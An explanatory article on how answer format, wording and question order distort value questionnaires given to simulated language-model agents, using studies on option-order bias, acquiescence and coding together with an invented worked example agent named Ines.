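# Question wording and order effects when simulated language-model agents are interviewed about their values

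## What an interview of a simulated agent measures

A simulated agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that a researcher prompts to act as a character. The character usually has a name, a job, some relationships and a stored record of past events. Researchers place groups of these agents in a simulated town or online forum and study how they interact. Some researchers also interview the agents about their values, such as how much loyalty, tradition or wealth matters to them. An interview wave is one round of interviews that every agent receives at the same point in the simulation. The difference between an agent's answers at two waves is its apparent change, which may not reflect a change in values because a language model's answers can also shift when only the question changes.

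### How a simulated agent works

The usual starting point is Smallville, a game-like town of 25 agents that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran for two days of game time in *Generative Agents*. They described each character in one paragraph. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, likes helping people, lives with his wife and son, and discusses local politics with a colleague. The program splits each paragraph into phrases and stores each phrase as a memory. It then adds whatever the agent does or perceives to the same list, called the memory stream, as a time-stamped sentence in plain English.

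The list soon grows too long to fit into a prompt, so a retrieval step selects from it. Each memory gets a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scales all three terms from 0 to 1. Recency falls with every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The top-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt.

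A further step, reflection, adds conclusions to the agent's memory stream, where later prompts can include them. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program gives the model the agent's 100 latest records. The model proposes questions that those records could answer, then draws conclusions from the relevant memories, such as that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. This step matters when measuring values because a reflection often states what the character cares about, and a later interview answer may simply repeat it.

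Designs differ in how firmly they fix the character. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text that still teaches this architecture, describes a short file with the character's name, age, traits and lifestyle that goes into every prompt. In Smallville, the program also regularly rebuilt a summary of each agent from retrieved memories, so the description could change as events accumulated. If a fixed file calls someone loyal, that word is in the prompt at every wave of interviews and probably keeps the answers consistent, but a rebuilt summary might drop it.

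### From question to answer

To interview an agent, the program puts together the description, the selected memories and the interviewer's question, and the model continues the text. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, spell out what "continues" means: the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the answer is built up from those probabilities piece by piece. This holds for multiple-choice questions too. There the researcher either matches the generated text to one of the options or reads off the probabilities of the options directly. In symbols, the answer is a draw from

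P(answer | description, memories, question)

and the result is an in-character self-report. To write that an agent "answers" or "remembers" is shorthand, as Park and colleagues note of their own text, and implies nothing about human-like agency.

Park and colleagues used interviews mainly to test whether agents were believable. They asked each agent 25 questions, such as what its weekday schedule was or what it would do if its breakfast were burning. At both the start and the end of the simulation, they asked each agent whether it knew of other residents. The share of all possible pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The researchers then checked the answers against the agents' memory streams and found that 6 of 453 were invented.

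An agent's answers about its values can't be checked against its memory stream. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) distinguish factual questions in human surveys, which have a true answer that could in principle be obtained from another source, from opinion questions, which don't. For a simulated agent, "Do you know of Maria Lopez?" is a factual question because the answer can be checked against the memory stream. The stream can't settle how much loyalty matters to the agent, because at most it contains a sentence on the subject that the model wrote earlier.

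Smallville also provides an early example of apparent value change. While the café worker Isabella Rodriguez was planning a party, other agents kept suggesting ideas, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. When an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues interpreted this as other agents' interests shaping her own. They also suspected that training the model to follow instructions had made the agents too cooperative. That training alone could have produced her answer, because agreeing is the cooperative reply to such a question. They report no earlier answer from Isabella and no answer to a differently worded question, so their evidence doesn't settle whether her interests changed.

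### Value questionnaires

Researchers who want a more systematic method than a conversation about literature usually borrow a questionnaire from psychology. The most common source is Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and guide a person's life. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close by), tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, where values that tend to go together, such as power and achievement, are neighbours, and values that conflict, such as achievement and benevolence, are on opposite sides.

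Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values indirectly. The respondent reads short descriptions of people and judges how similar each person is to themselves. One benevolence item describes someone who cares about being loyal to friends and wants to be devoted to people close to them. The respondent picks one of six answers, four of which indicate some likeness, from "very much like me" to "a little like me", and two of which indicate none. Researchers usually score the answers from 6 down to 1. Because some people rate nearly everything as important, Schwartz advises correcting each score for the respondent's average over all items, so that it reflects how a value ranks against the person's other values.

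People's scores on this questionnaire change a little between rounds even in studies that aren't measuring the effect of an event. Schwartz reports results for two groups of students who filled it in twice. For benevolence, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.82 for students in Israel, who repeated it after two weeks, and 0.62 for students in Germany, who repeated it after six weeks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the students' relative positions had not changed.

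Schwartz also considers whether such self-reports are lip service, and replies that they correlate with behaviour such as voting and the choice of a university subject. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, ran a similar check on seven language models. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, gave it the 40-item version of the questionnaire, and compared the pattern of answers with human data. The correlations were around 0.8. Links between values and behaviour also resembled the human ones, although "behaviour" here meant answers to further questionnaires and choices in a charity game. This is decent evidence that a model can keep a character's answers coherent, but it comes from prompted personas with no life history, and the researchers make no claim about internal states.

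The prompt's description of the character strongly affects the answers. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item values questionnaire, with all the items in one prompt. With plain instructions, the models' answers did not resemble those of a human population. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model to answer as a person with a particular value, the ranking of values and the correlations between them came close to human data.

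### One agent, two waves

Take an invented agent, Ines, who repairs ferries in a simulated harbour town. On day 2 she answers the loyalty item with "like me", a 5. On day 12 she answers "a little like me", a 3. In between, a friend borrowed her tools and sold them. It is tempting to write that betrayal made Ines value loyalty less, and it may be so. But at least seven things could have moved the answer:

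- The friend sold the tools, and a record of it is now among the memories in the prompt.
- The interviewers changed the answer format, say from six labelled boxes to a number between 1 and 6.
- They changed the wording, from being loyal to friends to standing by friends whatever they do.
- They changed the order. On day 12 the item came straight after a question about people who had let her down, or the six answers ran in the opposite direction.
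- The program stored the first interview, and the day-12 prompt contained her earlier answers.
- Nothing relevant changed, and the model happened to produce a different answer this time.
- The company that hosts the model replaced it between the waves, so a different program was continuing the text.

A claim about Ines's values concerns only the sold tools. Question effects are differences in answers that come from the format, wording or order of the questions when the agent's state is held fixed. A form is one complete version of the interview, with its format, wording and order all set.

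A stored interview deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because for some models a record of past answers can be enough to set up a character. In one experiment, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the sentence describing a character's values with a completed value questionnaire, then measured how closely the links between the models' values and behaviour matched those in humans. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation with the human links was 0.68 with the questionnaire and 0.66 with the description. For Qwen3-235B, it was only 0.17 with the questionnaire, compared with 0.56 with the description. The effect of past answers therefore has to be tested on the model in use.

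Sampling noise is variation between answers when the same agent, in the same state, gets the same question again. It occurs because the program draws each answer at random from a set of probabilities. Suppose that on day 2 the chances were 60 per cent for a 5, 30 per cent for a 4 and 10 per cent for a 3. Two interviews with an unchanged Ines would then give different answers 54 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent of the time a 5 would be followed by a 3. In a town of a hundred such agents, about six would seem to have lost faith in their friends overnight, although none had changed.

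The simplest remedy is to repeat each question many times. Yehudai and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times, which in Ines's case would estimate her average of 4.5 to within about 0.13. The other common approach is to set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable continuation. Rozen and colleagues ran their questionnaires at both zero and 0.7. A temperature of zero makes the answers repeatable, but it can exaggerate a small shift. If the chances for Ines moved to 45 per cent for a 5, 50 per cent for a 4 and 5 per cent for a 3, her average would fall by only 0.1, but her answer at temperature zero would drop from 5 to 4.

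### Why experience and question are hard to tell apart

Having tools stolen by a friend and being asked a question by an interviewer months later are very different events for a person, but they are nearly alike for a simulated agent like Ines. In this kind of simulation, the model normally stays the same between waves, and only the text it continues changes. The theft and the question are each a sentence or two of that text. Either can raise the probability that Ines answers 3, and you can't tell from the answer which one did. The two also interact, because the question helps determine which memories the program retrieves.

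The distinction between an agent's values and a question's distortion of them matters in practice, even though an agent that is only text may have no underlying values to distort. Someone who reports that betrayal lowers loyalty in simulated agents is making a claim about the effect of betrayal, and expects it to hold if a colleague asks about loyalty in other reasonable words. If loyalty drops under only one form of the question, the finding applies only to that form.

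Using the identical form at both waves removes the crudest errors, but research on people found long ago that the measured change can still depend on which items the form includes. Schwartz recounts an experiment on a four-item scale that sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who care more about freedom and self-expression. When Clarke and colleagues (1999) replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, in a direction that depended on the economy. More people were classified as materialists with the prices item when inflation was high, and with the jobs item when unemployment was high. A survey that kept the prices item through a burst of inflation would therefore have recorded a shift in values that might well not have appeared with the jobs item.

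### The split-ballot experiment

The standard way for survey researchers to isolate a question effect is a split-ballot experiment. They divide the respondents at random, give each half a different version of the question, and compare the answers. The halves differ only by chance, so a gap too large for chance must come from the question. Schuman and Presser revived this work, which had flourished in the 1940s and then lapsed, in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977). Their data archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (2006), holds more than 200 such experiments from 34 surveys.

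In a more recent example, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether every state should keep two seats in the Senate. One group also read that the population gap between the largest and smallest states had grown dramatically. That group was slightly more willing to amend the Constitution, but a majority across both versions still favoured two seats per state, so the wording affected some answers without changing the overall conclusion.

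Small samples also reveal only large effects. In most of the comparisons that Fowler (2004) reports, about 75 adults answered each version. With groups that small, two percentages near 50% can differ by about 16 points by chance alone.

The method applies directly to agents. Suppose Ines's town has 100 residents, and on day 2 a random 50 get the item about being loyal to friends while the other 50 get the one about standing by them whatever they do. The groups average 4.6 and 4.1. If individual scores typically lie about a point from the average, chance would produce gaps of around 0.2, so the half-point gap is probably a question effect. A team that gave everyone the loyalty wording on day 2 and the other wording on day 12 would have reported a half-point decline even if nothing had happened in the town.

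Comparing wordings doesn't show which one is right. Kalton and Schuman point out that split-ballot experiments on opinions test whether versions agree, and usually fail to identify the best one. Researchers can treat a large gap between versions as a warning and a small one as some reassurance.

One advantage of agents over people is that a researcher can save a snapshot of an agent, a copy of its prompt and memory at one moment, and run several separate interviews from it. Survey researchers need two groups of people to compare wordings, because someone who has answered one version of a question can't forget it before hearing the other. With agents, the researcher can give one copy of Ines the loyalty item and another copy the alternative, and neither copy has any record of the other's interview. Park and colleagues did something similar when they asked agents from the end of their simulation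 the same questions with different parts of the memory switched off. They didn't rerun the town for each condition because the reruns would have diverged.

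## Choosing the answer format: rating scales, forced choice or open answers

Anyone planning to interview Ines and her neighbours has to decide early on whether an answer will be a number on a scale, a choice between options, a few sentences in the agent's own words, or the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. Researchers have compared these formats mostly by questioning models directly or through short persona prompts, without the stored memories of a simulated agent. Their results are a good guide to which effects to look for, but they don't reliably predict how large those effects will be in a particular simulation.

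### What each format can show

A rating scale, such as Schwartz's with its six answers, records how much something matters. If an agent rates nearly everything highly, its ratings give little information about which value would win in a conflict. Average ratings can also hide a split. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models questions about men and women that could not be answered from the accompanying text. The average ratings showed almost no gender bias, because many strongly stereotyped ratings were cancelled out by strong ratings in the opposite direction. The whole spread of answers is worth looking at, since a town where half the agents had become fiercely loyal to their friends and half had given up on them could have the same average as before.

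A forced choice records which of two options the respondent prefers. Ines might have to choose between keeping a promise to a friend and taking a better-paid job. If she picks the promise on day 2 and the job on day 12, either loyalty has become less important to her or money has become more important. The two answers don't show which, or how close each choice was. A graded version, which also asks how strongly the respondent prefers one option, recovers some of that information. The options should also be equally attractive on the surface. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses graded choices between statements matched for social desirability. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, describes a set of items in which the second option is on average longer and more hedged, which could sway the choice.

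An open answer can contain things that no fixed option covers. Ines might reply that she would still help any friend who asked but would count her tools afterwards, which neither a rating of 5 nor a rating of 3 captures. But to compare open answers across waves, someone has to sort them into categories, and the sorting adds errors.

Reading a model's answer probabilities directly reveals shifts that a handful of interviews may miss. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, calculate that five answers drawn at a temperature of 0.7 will miss an option with a 10 per cent probability 81 per cent of the time. A temperature below 1 makes unlikely answers even rarer. However, many providers return probabilities only for the most likely words. A probability that is already close to 0 or 1 also has little room to move, which *Auditing Question-Order Effects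 in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) calls saturation.

### When models no longer had to choose

Much of the later work on answer formats cites *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). Its experiment used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

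Röttger and colleagues first kept the four options in the prompt but removed the instruction to pick one. All ten models then often failed to choose. The most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and four models gave no valid answers at all. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 per cent the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 per cent it argued both sides, but only 6 per cent were refusals.

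Röttger and colleagues then dropped the options and asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23, and no proposition moved the other way for either model. Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could explain this if it is stronger in multiple choice, but so could a general tendency to disagree in free text, which the researchers mention. Small rewordings of the instruction also changed answers in multiple choice, where GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions depending on whether it was asked for its "view", its "thoughts" or something similar.

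These models are now old, and the researchers asked for the models' own opinions, which developers had trained them to deny having. A model playing a character, such as a ferry repairer, has less reason to reply that it is only an AI. Later findings are also mixed. According to *GYROval*, Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions, while Kabir and colleagues found that cultural differences were stronger without fixed answer options. In the 2026 experiments by Merzlyakova and colleagues, Mistral 7B was the most gender-biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text.

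*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a newer model, GPT-5.4. The model played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways of handling emotions at work. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with ratings from 1 to 5, the links between personality and strategy were largely the same. For instance, in both formats, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express what they really felt. This supports using either format to compare one character with another. It leaves open whether the two formats put a character at the same level, which matters for any claim that a value has changed.

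### Eight ways to get a closed answer

Researchers who choose closed answers still need a way to get one from a model that generates text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods for doing this using 32 million simulated answers. They gave ten open-weight models the personal details of real respondents to four political surveys in the United States and Germany and had the models predict each person's answers. They also varied whether the options appeared in full or with letters, and whether their order was original or reversed.

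The table lists the methods and how well the answers agreed across these four layouts for the largest models (32 to 70 billion parameters). The measure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | How the program gets the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Reads the probability of each option as the first piece of the reply | 0.27 |
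| First-token restricted | Does the same, but blocks everything except the options | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after a fixed opening such as "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | Makes the model write one valid option in a fixed format | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Makes the model write its reasoning first, then one valid option | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | Makes the model write a probability for every option | 0.60 |
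| Open-ended classification | Lets the model write freely, then has it pick the matching option | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Lets the model write freely, then has it give a probability for every option | 0.69 |

The choice of method also affected how well the models predicted people's real answers. Ahnert and colleagues scored the predictions from 0 to 1 and estimated that restricted choice beat first-token probabilities by 0.23 and 0.24 on the two German election surveys, which had nine or ten options. On the American surveys, which had three or five options, the gain was only 0.02 to 0.03. Reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help. Ahnert and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their choice of method, avoid the three methods based on token probabilities, and consider the restricted methods first.

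Simulated agents like Ines have no human counterpart to compare with, so the agreement column matters more than accuracy. Restricted choice and open-ended classification have almost the same agreement, and restricted choice needs far less computing. Agreement also depends on model size, and was only 0.18 under restricted choice for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. However, the prompts cast the model as a political scientist predicting someone's answer, which is a different task from answering in character. Perfect agreement is also not necessarily the goal, as Ahnert and colleagues point out, because a short description of a person often doesn't determine their answer.

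First-token probabilities perform poorly because a model's reply may open with "My answer is" or "Sure", so the probabilities of the option letters as the first token need not match the answer the model goes on to write, as *My Answer is C* (2024) found for survey questions. A researcher who wants probabilities can instead score the complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". Shen and colleagues compared that method with first-token probabilities and generated text on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Scoring the complete answer was the most robust of the three according to *GYROval*, but all three varied considerably when the researchers changed the prompt style, the labels or the order of the options.

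### Option order and labels

An option-order effect is a change in the answer caused by the order in which the options are listed. In 2024 it looked serious enough to undermine the whole idea of surveying models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models and read off the probabilities of the letters. They measured what they call A-bias:

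A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options and the probability is averaged over all the orders of the answers. An unbiased model would score zero. Every model showed substantial A-bias, and it persisted when the researchers moved the letter A away from first place. The label therefore attracts answers in its own right, separately from the position.

To adjust for both effects, they asked each question with the answers in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and averaged the results. In their example, a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year, the model prefers the letter A whichever answer it labels. With "A. Yes" and "B. No", the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With the answers swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 in the first order and 0.16 in the second,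 so the average is 0.52.

After the adjustment, base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, split their answers almost evenly on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, so the content of the questions still had some effect, but their answers were closer to an even split than to the census. Even the GPT-4 model that came closest to the human data was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

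However, the models had no person to describe, and an even split is a reasonable reply to a question about a stranger. An agent with a description and memories should favor some options over others. If Ines's answers to an item are spread evenly over the options once their order is balanced, the item measures nothing about her, and any change in her answers between waves is noise.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models. They asked each model each question 25 times in its original form and under ten alterations, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Four alterations affected the answer options: reversing them, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, and appending a plea that the research was important. Five affected the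 question: three kinds of typing error, synonyms and a full paraphrase. The tenth combined a paraphrase with reversed options.

All nine models showed a recency bias, choosing the original first option more often when it moved to the end of the list. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to more than 2,000 per cent, with the largest for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 25 answers to an item had exactly the same distribution after the reversal on 69 per cent of items, compared with 50 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, 8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and none for Llama-3.2-1B. Larger models were generally steadier, but the figure for the small Mistral 7B was 68 per cent. The test is strict, because one different answer in 25 counts as a failure, and sampling noise alone will cause some failures.

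Nearly all the models also gave less stable answers on longer scales, such as ten points instead of four. When the scale had an explicit middle option, the larger models' average answers moved towards the centre, and on 11-point scales every model but the smallest chose the middle more often than any other answer. A team that added "neutral" to its scale between two waves of interviews could wrongly conclude that its agents had become more moderate. Removing "don't know" reduced stability less than reversing the options did. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options reduced it the most in eight of the nine models.

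Unlike Rupprecht and colleagues, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used personas. Reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Schwartz's six-answer scale this would be a full point, half of Ines's apparent fall from 5 to 3. The model was small, with 3.5 billion parameters, and the persona prompts did not seem to cause the shift.

Option order affects some newer models much less. An audit in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found clear order effects in only 20 of 90 comparisons, most of them for gpt-5-mini. That model leaned towards the last-listed option by up to 23 percentage points on yes/no questions, but towards the first-listed option by up to 16 points when it restated its answer in its own words. A correction designed for one answer format may therefore increase the bias in another, so it is safest to measure the effect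 on the model and format in use.

### Questionnaire scores and generated text

A score can be stable under every layout and still be a poor guide to what the character writes outside the questionnaire. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open-weight models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. Each model completed the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers presented the scale in both directions and averaged the results.

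For comparison, the researchers used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prewritten replies. Ratings by 681 people had established which values each reply is associated with. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigns to each full reply, so a model scores high on benevolence if it assigns high probability to the benevolent replies. This method covers only a fixed set of replies, not what the model would write on its own, but it is closer to ordinary output than a self-rating is.

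The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaire and replies was only about 0.3. Questionnaires and replies are still related, because people's own questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues think part of the explanation is that it is obvious what questionnaire items measure. An item about being loyal to friends is plainly about loyalty, so a model can answer all such items alike without any lasting disposition. When asked, models recognised the value or trait behind a questionnaire item far more often than the one behind a reply. After the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious, answers to items on the same personality trait became clearly less consistent, but the evidence of this was weaker for values.

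Their persona experiment is the most relevant to simulated agents. They told seven models to be, for example, over 80 or politically right-wing, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups of Europeans. A score of 1 means the two patterns are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Shifts on the 40-item questionnaire scored 0.60 on average, while shifts in the replies scored −0.03, so the personas changed how the models described themselves without a matching change in the text of their replies.

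This doesn't contradict the human-like links that Yehudai and colleagues found, which were mostly between questionnaires. The gap may be smaller for Ines, because her stored history is much more detailed than a demographic label, and the replies studied were advice to strangers rather than conversation in a harbour town. Until someone measures the gap for her, a fall in her loyalty rating is evidence about how she describes herself in character, but only weak evidence about how she will treat her friends.

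### Open answers and their coder

Ma and colleagues argue that simulations should rely much more on free text, which only 11 of the 53 studies they reviewed included. An open answer can reveal views that no option covers, and it often includes reasons, which help a researcher judge whether the model has captured the character and understood the question. Suppose Ines explains her 3 by saying that "friends" made her think of the man who sold her tools. The rating would then be about him, and she might be as loyal as ever to everyone else.

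A drawback of open answers is that the results also depend on the coder, whether a person or a model. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had three models sort 5,072 answers from a German survey into 22 reasons for taking part. Two human coders had agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. The models' performance differed greatly, and the effect of adding descriptions or examples to the prompt depended on the model. Only a version of GPT-4o with additional training on human-coded answers did well enough. Without that training, models made more errors in some categories than in others, which changed how common each reason appeared to be.

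Models can code free text accurately when the task is simple. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort replies into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and it matched human labels on 99 per cent of the replies from one model and all of those from the other. But the model coder that Merzlyakova and colleagues used put refusals, hedges and off-topic replies into one broad category, and they warn that this may explain part of the lower bias they measured in free text.

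Changing the coding prompt between waves can create an apparent change even when the agents' answers stay the same. For example, if 20 of the 100 residents give hedged answers about loyalty at both waves, but the day-2 prompt counts those answers as loyal and the day-12 prompt counts them as mixed, the loyal share drops by 20 percentage points. Researchers can easily avoid this by keeping the original text and coding all of it together after the last wave, with one model version and one prompt, in shuffled order and with the dates removed. They should also code a sample from each wave by hand, in case the model codes later answers less accurately than earlier ones.

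Closed answers need a little coding too, because models add words around the option they pick. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of matching replies to options and found that a simple word-matching rule beat a model they had trained for the job. Asking for a fixed output format reduced the share of rejected replies from about 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Even rejection rates this low can bias a comparison if they differ between waves.

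### What to fix and what to counterbalance

Some settings have no neutral version, so the best a researcher can do is choose one and keep it at every wave:

- the number of answers and their wording, including any middle option or "don't know";
- the instruction to choose, and the required output format;
- the method for extracting the answer, and the coder if there is one;
- the model version, the temperature, and whether the model reasons before answering;
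- whether the items come one at a time or all in one prompt.

Reasoning and temperature settings are easy to overlook. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly changed results on the World Values Survey, as did switching between random draws and a temperature of zero. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, found that Llama-3.3-70B's answers matched the human distribution about 8 per cent better when they put 16 questions in a single prompt than when they asked each question separately.

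Researchers can present the answer options in several orders and average over them. For a rating scale, this means running the item from the same snapshot with the scale in each direction equally often. Random order works for a forced choice between unranked options, but not for a scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The letters or numbers should stay in their usual sequence while the answers move, so that each answer appears equally often with each label. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does this with two options labelled 1 and 2, so a preference for the label 1 favours both options equally. Kreutner and colleagues' free software, QSTN, can reverse options and swap labels automatically.

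Using the same order of answer options at every wave cancels order bias out of the measured change only if the bias is constant, and it may not be. The bias probably has more influence when the agent's description and memories leave the answer open, and the events under study can make an answer less certain. Suppose Ines averages 4.4 on day 2 when "very much like me" comes first and 4.6 when it comes last. By day 12 her memories of friends conflict, and the averages are 3.9 and 4.7. A team that always put "very much like me" first would report a fall of 0.5, and a team that always put it last would report a rise of 0.1. This is a form-by-wave interaction, meaning that the measured change depends on the form of the interview. Averaging the two orders gives a balanced estimate, a fall of 0.2, but readers also need the two separate figures to see how much that estimate depends on the order.

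## Wording the questions without suggesting the answer

The wording of a question can push an agent towards one answer. The table shows four common ways this happens, using questions an interviewer might ask Ines.

| What pushes the answer | Neutral version | Loaded version |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to agree with | When a friend needs help and you have work to finish, which usually comes first? | Do you agree that friends should come before work? |
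| Socially desirable phrasing | How important or unimportant is it to you to stand by your friends? | How important is it to you to be a true friend who never lets people down? |
| A cue to the interviewer's view | How important or unimportant is it to you to stand by your friends? | I've always thought loyalty was overrated. How important is it to you to stand by your friends? |
| A presupposed change | How important or unimportant is it to you at the moment to stand by your friends? | How has this winter changed how much your friends matter to you? |

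As with option order, repeating the same loaded question at every wave removes its bias from comparisons between waves only if the bias stays constant. An agent with ten fresh memories of betrayal may be more easily led to agree that "loyalty is overrated" than it was on day 2. A question that leads nearly every agent to answer at the top of the scale also hides any later rise.

### Statements to agree with

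Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether language models show acquiescence, the tendency to agree that survey researchers have long seen in people. They rewrote 176 two-answer questions from Pew Research Center surveys to suggest the first answer. For example, one question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the new version began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested that it was more united. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version from each of nine models, all variants of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. Six models moved significantly towards the suggested answer, one moved significantly away from it, and two showed no clear change.

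Besides acquiescence, the study tested for four other human biases, which concerned the order of the options, the addition of a "don't know" option, the presence of a middle option, and the choice between "forbid" and "not allow". No model followed the human pattern on all five. For example, people are usually more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly showed this pattern, and the three Llama 2 models without chat training strongly showed the opposite. The evidence on "forbid" is weak, though, because the rewritten questions sometimes differed in more than the verb. In the published example, one version calls voting a privilege that comes with responsibilities and the other calls it a fundamental right.

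Tjuatja and colleagues also made three kinds of edit that earlier research had found harmless for people, such as replacing a letter or scrambling the letters inside longer words. Every model's answers changed significantly in at least some of these tests. On the acquiescence questions, each kind of misspelling moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers two to five times as far as "Wouldn't you agree" did, and in the opposite direction. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had extra training on human ratings, were affected less than the basic versions by loaded wording but more by misspellings. When a misspelling significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was on average 68 per cent larger in the chat version.

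These are old models, but Rupprecht and colleagues later included typing errors and paraphrases among the alterations they tried on newer ones. A team that corrects a typing error in its loyalty question between two waves has therefore changed the form, even though no human respondent would notice. Because one neutral wording isn't enough to rely on, a team can write three or four neutral versions of each item and use all of them at every wave to see whether the answers change in the same direction.

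Wording affects people less when they hold strong opinions, but firm answers from a language model may not be similarly stable. Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relationship across models between how evenly a model spread its answers over the options and how far rewording moved them. Those models weren't playing a character, so the result may not hold for Ines. Still, even if a detailed description makes her answers consistent under one wording, they may change under another.

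### A bias towards "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected to the way the earlier study had rewritten its items. "Wouldn't you agree?" is a negative question, and it isn't always clear whether a "yes" to it means agreement. The negative form also affects people's answers in its own right. Braun therefore tested five versions of each question, illustrated here with a clause from a contract:

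- Neutral: What kind of clause is this, valid or void?
- Yes/no: Is this clause valid?
- Agree: Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Negated: Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Disagree: Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

Five newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, each answered about 38,000 such prompts in English, German and Polish. In English, the models answered "no" to the yes/no version between 31 and 203 per cent more often than they chose the second option ("void") in the neutral version. The "agree" version had a similar effect. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they chose "void" in the neutral version, although "no" there means that the clause is valid. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", regardless of its meaning. The German and Polish answers showed no clear pattern.

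The published counts support the first part of this finding better than the second. In the "disagree" version, "no" means "valid", so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of "valid" answers to the neutral version. All five models chose "valid" more often than "void" in the neutral version, and by this comparison the models answered "no" too rarely.

Another check is to combine the answers to the "agree" and "disagree" versions. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of the two for each clause, and so to half of all the questions. In Braun's English data, GPT-4o answered "no" 51 per cent of the time, but the other four models did so only 35 to 40 per cent of the time. By this measure, those four leaned towards "yes", as people do. In every English comparison, though, models accepted the first option less often when the question named only that option.

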